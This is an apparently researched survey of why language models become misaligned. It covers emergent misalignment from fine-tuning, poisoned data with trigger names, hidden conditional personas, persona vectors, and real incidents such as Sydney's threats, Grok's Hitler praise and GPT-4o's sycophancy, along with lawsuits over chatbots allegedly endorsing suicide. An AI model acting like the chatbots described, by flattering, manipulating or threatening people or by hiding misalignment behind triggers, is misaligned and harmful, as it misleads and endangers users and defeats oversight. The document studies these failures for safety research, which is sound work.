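Insecure code has a less reliable effect. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on it and had them complete 240 sentences, including one about how the speaker would respond to a betrayal. A version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote that the speaker would hunt the person down with a gun. But only two of the 12 models became clearly worse than their secure-code versions in both training runs, and those two each had more than 200 billion weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. Size matters less when the training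 data is harmful advice, since Vetter and colleagues' models had only 7 to 27 billion weights.

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that the insecure-code effect comes from training for too long. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, stopping early would have left a model with at least 90% of the coding skill and no statistically significant misalignment, though a small effect could have gone undetected. For models trained on reckless medical advice, preventing misalignment by stopping early meant sacrificing more of the task. However, the test questions about harm and safety overlapped with what those models had learned to do.

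### Why the reason for the code matters

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes, and found no emergent misalignment. This shows that flawed code alone doesn't explain the result. If bad code damaged the model directly, the user's reason for requesting it should have made little difference.

The persona selection model can explain the difference, because a teacher who supplies dangerous code on request is being helpful, not careless or malicious.

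Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this into a general method. Before fine-tuning, they add a system prompt to each example, instructing the model to show the unwanted trait. They then train on these examples and leave out the prompt when testing the model. In one demonstration, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English but often still used capitals.

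The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, though the model still learned to write such code. Schreiber and Goldstein report that misalignment in a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, fell from roughly 20% to 3%. A prompt of similar length about writing code, with no mention of errors, didn't help.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt works by making the bad answer less surprising. As an invented example, suppose a model gives a piece of sabotage a probability of 1%. The training loss is then −log 0.01, or 4.6. If the prompt asks for malice and raises the probability to 50%, the loss is only 0.69. The smaller loss puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves without the prompt.

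The same prompt worked on a dataset in which the assistant only expressed unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on these answers also caused emergent misalignment, although none of them was harmful. Tan and colleagues think the model treats the answers as a sign of bad intent. The model may also associate them with people who are mocking the question, which would fit later findings about sarcasm inside the model.

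### Misalignment that returns in the right context

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that a GPT-4.1 version of the seemingly harmless educational model gave misaligned answers when test questions included cues from its training, such as a statement that the task was educational. After inoculation prompting, the inoculation prompt itself could likewise bring back the bad behaviour, as could harmless prompts with a similar form or even prompts with the opposite meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that restored the behaviour most strongly produced internal activity closest to the activity under the original prompt.

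Mixing in good examples can also hide the problem. When Dubiński and colleagues added ordinary helpful conversations to the insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But a model trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22% of the time when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings. Further training on up to 10,000 helpful conversations didn't fully remove the effect.

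In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages from a user bored on a fishing trip, and to none of those from a user bored on a road trip.

These findings weaken the idea that fine-tuning gives the model one new character. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only in certain contexts. Betley later proposed the same for reinforcement learning in *RL creates split personas*. The remedies are still useful because they usually lower the rate even when the cue is present. But good answers to standard questions are weak evidence that a model is safe.

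### Old bird names and diluted poison

Fine-tuning can also bring out characters that are not malicious. In a later study, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 outdated American bird names. The names came from an 1838 book by the naturalist John James Audubon. The model took on a broad 19th-century persona. The training answers contained only bird names, so the rest of the persona must have come from what the model already knew about the period.

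The same researchers had earlier caused misalignment by training a model on lists of numbers that included 666, 911 and 1488. These numbers have evil connotations only because people associate them with the devil, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and neo-Nazism. Both experiments are good evidence that fine-tuning draws on associations from human culture, though they don't show which texts the model learned those associations from.

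Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, used the bird names to test how adding harmless data changes the effect of a small "poisoned" dataset, one that could teach an unwanted trait. They trained Qwen3-8B on 600 requests for a bird, each starting with the name Michael and answered with an outdated bird name. When they later asked general questions in Michael's name, 8.1% of the answers showed a 19th-century persona. They then added 20,000 clean examples, in which users called James or Alice received bird names still in use. The rate for Michael rose to 71.9% but stayed low for other users.

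The name of the paper refers to homeopathy's claim, which is false for medicines, that dilution makes a remedy stronger. Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the request for a bird and the name Michael always appear together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the old-fashioned answers. Clean examples contain the request without the name, which leaves the name as the likely cause. The share of the trait that appears when someone uses the trigger name is:

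L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the two kinds of task are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the pull back towards the original model. With 5,000 poisoned examples, no clean data, and the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises L to 76% if they are of the same kind, but leaves it at 3% if they are unrelated (q = 0).

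Misalignment followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. In the poisoned examples, an assistant cheated on simple tasks under an inoculation prompt, and in the clean ones it worked honestly under an ordinary prompt. Before training, 4.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned. Training on only poisoned examples raised the rate to 6.7%, while training on a dataset of the same size with a fifth of the examples poisoned and the rest clean raised it to 15.7%. Under the ordinary prompt, the rate stayed at about 4.5%.

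Testing a suspicious dataset on its own can therefore miss the effect it has when mixed with other data. Something similar might happen in pretraining, since a web crawl also contains harmful text alongside much similar harmless text, but Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning. They used small language models and designed the poisoned data to have an obvious trigger.

### How researchers find a direction and test it

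All these experiments look only at the model's outputs. To find out whether fine-tuning reuses something the model learned in pretraining, researchers have to look at its internal activity, the list of numbers that each layer produces for each token.

Chen and colleagues introduced one method in 2025. They look for a persona vector, a direction in this activity that corresponds to a trait such as evil or sycophancy. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the steps:

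1. Write two opposite instructions, for example one asking for an evil character and one for a harmless character.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under each instruction. A second model discards answers that make no sense or don't show the intended character.
3. At one layer, average the activity over the tokens of the evil answers, and do the same for the harmless ones.
4. Subtract the harmless average from the evil average. The difference is the persona vector.
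5. While the model answers neutral questions, add a multiple of the vector to its activity and check whether the answers become more evil.

Suppose a layer had only three numbers, with an average of (2, 7, 1) for evil answers and (2, 3, 1) for harmless ones. The persona vector would be (0, 4, 0). If the activity for some other answer were (1, 2, 5), adding half the vector would change it to (1, 4, 5).

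The first four steps find only a correlation, because evil and harmless answers also differ in vocabulary and subject. The last step, steering, tests whether the direction affects behaviour. Li and colleagues also used steering to make models trained on 4chan text less toxic.

A second method uses a sparse autoencoder and doesn't require researchers to name the trait first. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features, chosen from a dictionary that may contain millions. Each feature has its own direction, and researchers work out what it represents by reading the texts that activate it most. They then compare the features' activity before and after fine-tuning, and steer the model with those that have become more active.

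Steering experiments also need a control, because a strong enough push in any direction can disrupt a model. Vetter and colleagues steered each of three models with 50 randomly chosen features. The highest rate of coherent misaligned answers averaged at most 0.2% for these features, compared with 2% to 5% for features selected for their meaning. Only about a fifth of the selected features caused misalignment.

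### The toxic persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the model's activity while it processed pretraining text. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, and picked out the 1,000 features whose activity rose most on questions that might bring out misalignment. They then used steering to narrow these down to ten.

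The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature. Among texts from the web, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and it was also active on jailbreaks that ask a chatbot to play a role. Increasing it in the ordinary GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and reducing it in the misaligned models made their answers less harmful. The change in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the rest of those the researchers examined.

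Several of the other nine features responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice and sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. The toxic persona feature led to more suggestions to break the law but not to more factual errors, while a feature for satire did increase errors. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of behaviour in any fine-tuned model, so "toxic persona" describes only part of the change.

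Like Marks and colleagues, Wang and colleagues think that training on wrong answers strengthens a bad persona the model had already learned in pretraining, and that the character's other habits come with it. Three further results fit this account:

- Reinforcement learning can cause the same misalignment. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer, so the model must already have something for it to strengthen.
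- Models trained this way sometimes named a new character in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona" or DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a role from well-known jailbreak prompts.
- Training on a little over a hundred examples of secure code almost completely removed the misalignment, and a similar amount of good health advice worked nearly as well.

Another explanation is that fine-tuning wears away earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein favour this view because the best-behaved models in their experiment deteriorated most. But Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. *Emergent Misalignment* (Evans, 2025) also reports the effect in models not yet trained on human preferences. Losing safety training therefore can't be the whole cause, though it may make the problem worse.

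The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models still passed the standard test for misalignment. The feature may have been detecting the kind of hidden misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues later brought out with contextual cues.

### Where the Assistant sits

The helpful assistant persona has its own direction in a model's internal activity. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models play 275 roles and averaged each model's internal activity for each role. In all three, the main difference among the roles was how closely they resembled the default Assistant. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the Assistant end, and bards, ghosts and sea monsters were towards the other. The researchers define the Assistant Axis as the average activity of the default Assistant minus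 the average across the roles.

They then tested whether the axis already meant something before post-training. They took it from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base models as they continued openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant, the base models more often described therapists, consultants, and friendly and helpful traits, and less often described people with a religious purpose. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant is built mainly on helpful human characters from pretraining, with the knowledge that it is an AI added later.

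The completions about therapists and consultants support this well, but these base models may also have learned from web pages that quote chatbots. In that case, the axis could reflect earlier assistants as well as human professionals.

Post-training doesn't firmly fix a model in the Assistant persona. In simulated conversations about coding and writing, the models stayed close to the Assistant's usual position, but they moved away from it when a simulated user described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. Harmful answers became more common further from the Assistant, though a model playing a demon gave more of them than one playing an angel at about the same distance.

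Lu and colleagues therefore tried activation capping, which raises activity along the axis to a level typical of the Assistant whenever it falls below that level. Capping cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

### How early the directions form

Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for persona vectors in 17 saved versions of OLMo-3 7B from different points in pretraining. A base model can't reliably follow a system prompt, so they described a character called Alex, who "operates with intent to cause harm", and had the model continue the text.

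Researchers could extract working persona vectors after 0.22% of pretraining, about 13 billion tokens. The vectors may form even sooner, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent text. The evil vector appeared early, while the humour vector barely worked even at the end of pretraining. Vectors from the base model also steered the fully post-trained chatbot. Post-training made the evil and sycophantic vectors less effective, mostly during preference training, but did not erase them.

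This is the best evidence that such traits come from ordinary pretraining text. OLMo-3's midtraining data, much of it synthetic, came long after the vectors had formed, so it can't have been their source. At 0.22%, the model had processed mainly web pages, academic papers and code. People probably wrote most of this material, though recent web pages include some text written by chatbots.

The vectors still changed a good deal during pretraining. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and two random directions in a space this large score close to 0. The results for Apertus, the second model tested, were also less clear-cut. Its evil vector had almost no effect on the finished chatbot when extracted before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining, although the vectors for rudeness and sycophancy worked better.

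In *Aligned Probing* (2026), Waldis, Gautam and colleagues studied toxicity itself in more than 20 models from the OLMo, Llama and Mistral families. They trained probes, like those in Li and colleagues' experiment, on 22,000 texts from *RealToxicityPrompts* to predict a text's Perspective score from a model's internal activity. The better the prediction, the more information about toxicity the activity must contain. This information was strongest in the first third of the layers and emerged early in pretraining.

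Models with more information about a prompt's toxicity tended to write less toxic continuations, and the researchers also found evidence that the relationship was causal. This supports Li and colleagues' claim that a model needs to represent toxicity well to avoid it. But training one model on preferences to make it less toxic also removed some of this information, so recognising toxicity is probably not the only way to avoid it.

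Waldis and colleagues also conclude that models amplify toxicity more than people do. After toxic prompts, the most toxic of 25 model continuations scored 0.61 on average, 0.27 above the original human text. This comparison is biased against the models because it uses only one human continuation per prompt. After non-toxic prompts, even the most toxic model continuation scored slightly below the human text on average.

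### From a feature back to a document

Finding out which documents taught a model a trait is much harder. Vetter and colleagues measured how strongly each of 23 features that caused misalignment in their four models responded to a million web pages. They used pages from Olmo 3's open training data because the developers of the four models have not released their own.

The pages with the strongest responses included descriptions of fictional villains on fan sites, stories of domination, sarcastic posts about politics, and victims' first-person accounts of abuse. A filter that removed every page with a strong response would therefore delete the victims' accounts too.

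A feature that represents villains will respond to pages about villains, whether or not it was learned from them. To look for a causal link, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on 500 or 1,000 of the relevant pages, cleaned up and paired with suitable requests. The models gave few misaligned answers and often became incoherent. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a version of Gemma 3 that also wrote nonsense about a third of the time.

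The researchers then had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers based on the same pages. Fine-tuning on these gave Gemma 3 a misalignment rate of up to 10.4%, with less than 10% of its answers incoherent. Questions and answers based on random pages gave 4.0% under the same settings. The misalignment rate depended on both the subject of the pages and the way a language model had presented it.

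Vetter and colleagues suggest that the synthetic examples attached an existing character to the role of assistant rather than teaching a new one. Minder and colleagues' results on persona binding also support this. If this is right, a model can learn a villain's character from a novel, but the chatbot would behave like a villain only if later training linked that character to the assistant role.

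The experiment doesn't show whether the feature would have formed without these pages. Testing that would require removing them and pretraining the model again, which Vetter and colleagues could not afford. The evidence so far therefore supports the claim that fine-tuning reuses traits learned in pretraining, but it doesn't connect any trait to particular human texts.

### Would the tools notice something new?

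Even the evidence that fine-tuning reuses existing features may partly be a result of the methods. Wang and colleagues built their dictionary of features by training an autoencoder on activity from pretraining text. When they compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, they could only see changes in features already in the dictionary. If fine-tuning had also created a new feature, the autoencoder might have missed it or represented it as a mixture of old ones. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their work. Persona vectors have a related problem, because researchers find only the traits they think to look for.

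In three of Vetter and colleagues' models, steering to strengthen a single existing feature that fine-tuning had suppressed cut the misalignment caused by medical advice from more than 20% to 2.5% or less. That leaves little for an undiscovered feature to explain, at least on the eight standard questions. But the misalignment from security advice was harder to remove, and steering can suppress a behaviour without acting on its original cause.

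All these fine-tuning runs were also short, so they probably left most of the network unchanged. Commercial post-training is longer and broader, so new features have more opportunity to form. Wang and colleagues suggest that studying it may require other tools, such as crosscoders. These learn a shared dictionary of features from a model before and after training, so they are more likely to find features that exist only afterwards.

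## Hostile and manipulative replies from deployed chatbots

Some hostile and manipulative replies have reached real users, whereas Anthropic's blackmail test took place in a fictional company. In most of the best-known cases, the company published an explanation. A company has reason to blame a faulty instruction rather than faulty training data, because a faulty instruction is less embarrassing and quicker to fix. But the company can also read the logs and rerun the system, so its account is usually the best evidence available. The table leaves out false statements about real people.

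| Incident | What the chatbot wrote | Best-supported immediate cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, March 2016 | Racist and antisemitic tweets | Hostile users | Microsoft's apology, with little technical detail |
| Bing, February 2023 | Threats and declarations of love | Long conversations | Microsoft's review of the first week |
| AI Overviews, May 2024 | Advice to put glue in pizza sauce | Retrieval of a forum joke | Google's account and the joke itself |
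| Gemini, November 2024 | A message telling a student to die | Unknown | No detailed explanation |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Excessive flattery and agreement | Rewards in post-training | OpenAI's account and the withdrawal of the update |
| Grok, July 2025 | Praise for Hitler | Instructions, combined with users' posts | xAI's tests of individual instructions |

### Hostile users and long conversations

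Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016, before today's kind of language model existed. Within a day it was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, and the company took it offline. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by some users on a weakness it had overlooked. Some of the worst tweets were text that users had told Tay to repeat.

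Much of Tay's hostile text came from users after its release, so it is weak evidence about training corpora, even though people often cite it as proof that chatbots absorb the worst of the internet. Current chatbots generally don't adjust their weights during a conversation, but users can still influence later versions if the company trains on their messages or ratings.

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot based on a modern language model to its Bing search engine. It sometimes called itself Sydney, its internal code name. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, it declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. GeekWire reported that the conversation left Roose too unsettled to sleep. The chatbot also threatened users who had published its confidential instructions or written about its behaviour.

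Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* (2023) traced the unwanted replies to sessions of 15 or more questions and gave two likely reasons. Very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting, so most people would never see it.

Both reasons concern the conversation's text and fit the mixture-of-writers account, in which each strange or hostile message makes another more likely. Lu and colleagues later measured a similar effect in open models, which moved away from the Assistant persona during emotional conversations. Microsoft responded to its chatbot's behavior by limiting sessions to five questions. By 22 February, less than a week after making what Associated Press (2023) called major fixes, it was bringing the chatbot to its phone apps.

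Microsoft's explanation covers why the chatbot drifted, but not why it became a jealous lover. Roose had asked it about its "shadow self", a term from Jungian psychology for the hidden, darker part of a personality, which invited it to play a troubled character. Fiction is a plausible source for how the model learned to talk like such a character, but nobody has tested this by training a version of the model without fiction.

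Users gave a thumbs-up to 71% of Bing's AI answers in the same week. A chatbot can therefore have a good average rating and still, in rare cases, give very disturbing replies.

### A forum joke as cooking advice

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, short answers written by a language model, to search users across the United States. One recommended thickening pizza sauce with an eighth of a cup of glue. Popular Science's *Google's AI Overview tells you to eat glue. (Don't.)* linked the advice to a joke posted on Reddit about ten years earlier and reported that some people blamed Google for training its model on Reddit.

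Retrieval is a better explanation. According to Google's *AI Overviews* (2024), the feature looks up web pages and is built to show only information that the top results support. The system had found sarcastic forum posts and presented them as advice. It made the same mistake when someone asked how many rocks to eat. Almost nobody had asked this question before, and one of the few pages on the subject was a satirical article that a geological software company had republished.

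Google's explanation fits the details, though the company is defending its own product. The answer closely matched one old post, and the company's remedies included limiting satire and users' posts in the answers, which doesn't require retraining a model. Removing Reddit from the training corpus wouldn't have stopped the system from retrieving the joke. It might have made the problem worse, since a model trained on less sarcasm may be less able to recognise it.

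The episode also shows that collections of chatbot failures can include fakes. Google found that many of the screenshots in circulation were fake, including some in which an AI Overview appeared to give dangerous advice about smoking during pregnancy.

### Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on X (formerly Twitter). On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Members of a US congressional task force wrote in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) that Grok had repeated a neo-Nazi trope about Jews more than 100 times in an hour.

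Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update late on 7 July accidentally restored a set of old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. xAI ran experiments that included removing parts of the instructions, and identified three lines as responsible for the behavior. They instructed Grok to be blunt and not worry about offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to write replies that sounded human and kept people engaged.

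According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritize engaging replies over its core values and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread. xAI's evidence is stronger than Microsoft's for Sydney because xAI changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. However, xAI didn't publish detailed results, so outsiders can't check them.

Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to a different instruction. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI had publicly changed Grok's system prompt to say it shouldn't avoid "politically incorrect" claims. In both accounts, the cause is an instruction, and a one-line instruction can have a large effect, as Deshpande and colleagues showed when they asked ChatGPT to play a bad person.

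The instructions explain why the replies appeared that day, but none of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler. Grok could have copied some of the hateful content from the posts it was answering, but Engadget reports that some replies contained Nazi references that nobody had prompted. The model had probably learned these from its training data, which included posts from X. Czopek also concludes that training probably played a part.

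### A reply without an explanation

In November 2024, Google's Gemini was helping a graduate student in Michigan with coursework about older people when it told him that he was a burden on society and asked him to die. Google described the reply as nonsensical and said it had acted to prevent similar ones. Calling the reply nonsensical doesn't explain much, because it was coherent and plainly hostile.

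The conversation had been long and included questions about abuse, which could have made hostile language more likely. Chance may also have played a part, since a service that writes billions of replies will occasionally begin one in a very unlikely way and then continue in the same style. The message resembles abuse that people post online, so the model could plausibly have learned such language from its training text, but Google hasn't released the evidence needed to confirm this.

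### How rewards produce sycophancy

The cause of sycophancy is easier to study than the cause of a single outburst, because it is common enough to measure. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made the first full study of it in commercial chatbots. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in four ways:

- They asked for comments on poems, arguments and solutions to mathematics problems. The assistants were more positive when the user claimed to like the text and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.
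- They challenged answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistants often apologised for correct answers and sometimes replaced them with wrong ones. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions.
- They had the user tentatively suggest a wrong answer. This reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.
- They attributed famous poems to the wrong poets. The assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked directly.

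To see whether human preferences encourage this behaviour, the researchers examined 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's training data. A person had already marked the better reply in each pair. GPT-4 compared the replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a model of how each feature affects the choice:

p(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σᵢ αᵢφᵢ))

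Here φᵢ is 1 if reply A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight αᵢ measures how much people favour that feature. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. People also favoured truthful replies. No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points.

Even a small preference can have a large effect once a company trains on it. In the standard theory, reward training with a penalty for moving away from the original model leads to:

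new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

A smaller β means a weaker penalty. Suppose a flattering reply and a frank one start out equally likely, and raters prefer the flattering one 56% of the time. This corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.56 / 0.44), or about 0.24. With β = 0.1, the flattering reply becomes about 11 times (e^2.4) as likely as the frank one, so the model flatters 92% of the time.

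In real training, the reward also favours truth. Developers usually train a preference model, which predicts people's choices, and use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that confirmed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the correction higher when it came with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false reply higher 45% of the time.

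However, when the researchers used this preference model to pick the best of several replies, two kinds of sycophancy became less common. Sycophantic feedback and repetition of users' mistakes both increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present at the start. Sharma and colleagues conclude that pretraining and training on example dialogues probably also contribute.

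### The GPT-4o update

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, showed how changing a model's rewards can affect its replies. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company had recognised the problem and changed the system prompt to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

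The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations makes sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

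OpenAI's tests before release mostly missed the sycophancy. The new version scored well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. This was a poor safeguard, because users tend to like a model that flatters them.

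The rise in sycophancy after an OpenAI update is good evidence that post-training can produce manipulative behaviour that is not simply copied from the web. OpenAI makes such updates by giving a pretrained model new post-training, and it ended the problem by returning to the previous version. The amount of flattery on the web can't explain such a sudden change.

OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison in which it removed only the new reward. The update also included "fresher data", which the company doesn't describe further. The model probably learned to flatter from human writing, since Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a working direction for sycophancy in base models. The rewards made the model flatter more often, including with people who needed someone to disagree with them.

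### Ratings, judges and user profiles

Later studies help show which kinds of feedback are responsible. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over their personal decisions. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't fit their values, which many regretted.

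The same researchers tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used it to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite such behaviour. This made little difference to how often the chosen reply was harmful. Raw ratings therefore seem to reward this behaviour more than a carefully trained preference model does. This fits OpenAI's account, in which user ratings weakened a better signal, though the two companies' systems may differ in many ways.

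In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) question how much human preferences contribute to sycophancy. They point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. In three datasets where people chose between two replies, the replies were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in two datasets and 52% in the third.

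Much of this preference was for agreement with claims that deserved it. For false claims about morals or relationships, visitors to a public website for comparing chatbots favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points, while paid annotators in five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

These figures weaken the idea that people simply want flattery, but a small preference for it can still matter if training amplifies it. This study offers modest direct evidence of amplification. Developers now often use a language model to assign rewards during training, so the researchers wrote scoring guides for such a model, emphasising values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, a small Llama model trained with these guides agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with guides that played down the same values. The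 researchers had picked values likely to cause problems, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

Placing a profile of the user directly before the question had a larger effect, without any training. It raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. A previous conversation with a different person also raised it, while a long analytical text slightly lowered it. Sycophancy can therefore come from the text a chatbot is given when it answers, as well as from its training. OpenAI suspected that its memory feature contributed in this way.

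### Lawsuits over psychological harm

Many people have sued OpenAI over conversations with ChatGPT that they say ended in delusions, injury or suicide. Their complaints are allegations and include only the messages their side selected. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes Zane Shamblin, who told ChatGPT on the morning of his death that it was time to end his life. The chatbot allegedly replied with praise and a farewell. In another case, the Raine family argues that ChatGPT was a defective product, less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

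In February 2026 a San Francisco court combined the early stages of twelve product liability cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave information about self-harm. The cases came from several California counties and concern GPT-4o, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, a campaign group that represents some of the plaintiffs.

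The number of suits grew sharply in the autumn. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 new complaints on 13 and 14 October, eight of them from state attorneys general. Florida had already sued in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of false claims about safety. They also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users to keep them engaged and dependent.

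Three of the private suits come from Tech Justice Law (2026). In one, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, alleges that over three months ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. In the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of manipulation led to psychosis, from which they are recovering. In mid-October, the plaintiffs' lawyers expected all three suits to join the San Francisco proceeding, where the earlier cases had not yet reached trial.

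Other suits concern dangerous advice more than manipulation. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

Makers of companion chatbots, which play a friend, partner or fictional character, have faced similar claims. In the best-known case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) sets out the company's defence that the US constitution protects the chatbot's output as speech, and that product liability law doesn't apply to a service or to ideas. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

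The claims against OpenAI can't all rest on the update it withdrew. That version was in use for less than a week, but several plaintiffs describe conversations that lasted months. Those plaintiffs would need evidence about GPT-4o's overall design, which OpenAI's internal documents could provide. A court would also have to decide whether the conversations caused the harm, which is hard to establish when someone may already have been unwell.

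### How common harmful conversations are

Incidents and lawsuits don't show how often chatbots harm people, because nobody counts the uneventful conversations alongside them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, without people reading users' messages.

The researchers rated how strongly each conversation could distort the user's beliefs. They rated a conversation as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot. They also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written.

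| Pattern | Share of conversations | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| User in a severely vulnerable state | 0.3% | 300 |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |

These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

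Flattering agreement was the most common way Claude could distort users' beliefs, and outright fabrication was rare. In some conversations, it responded to claims of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of a conspiracy. Users generally asked for this reassurance and built on it, so the distortion often grew as the conversation continued. This pattern is more like the GPT-4o problem than Sydney's threats.

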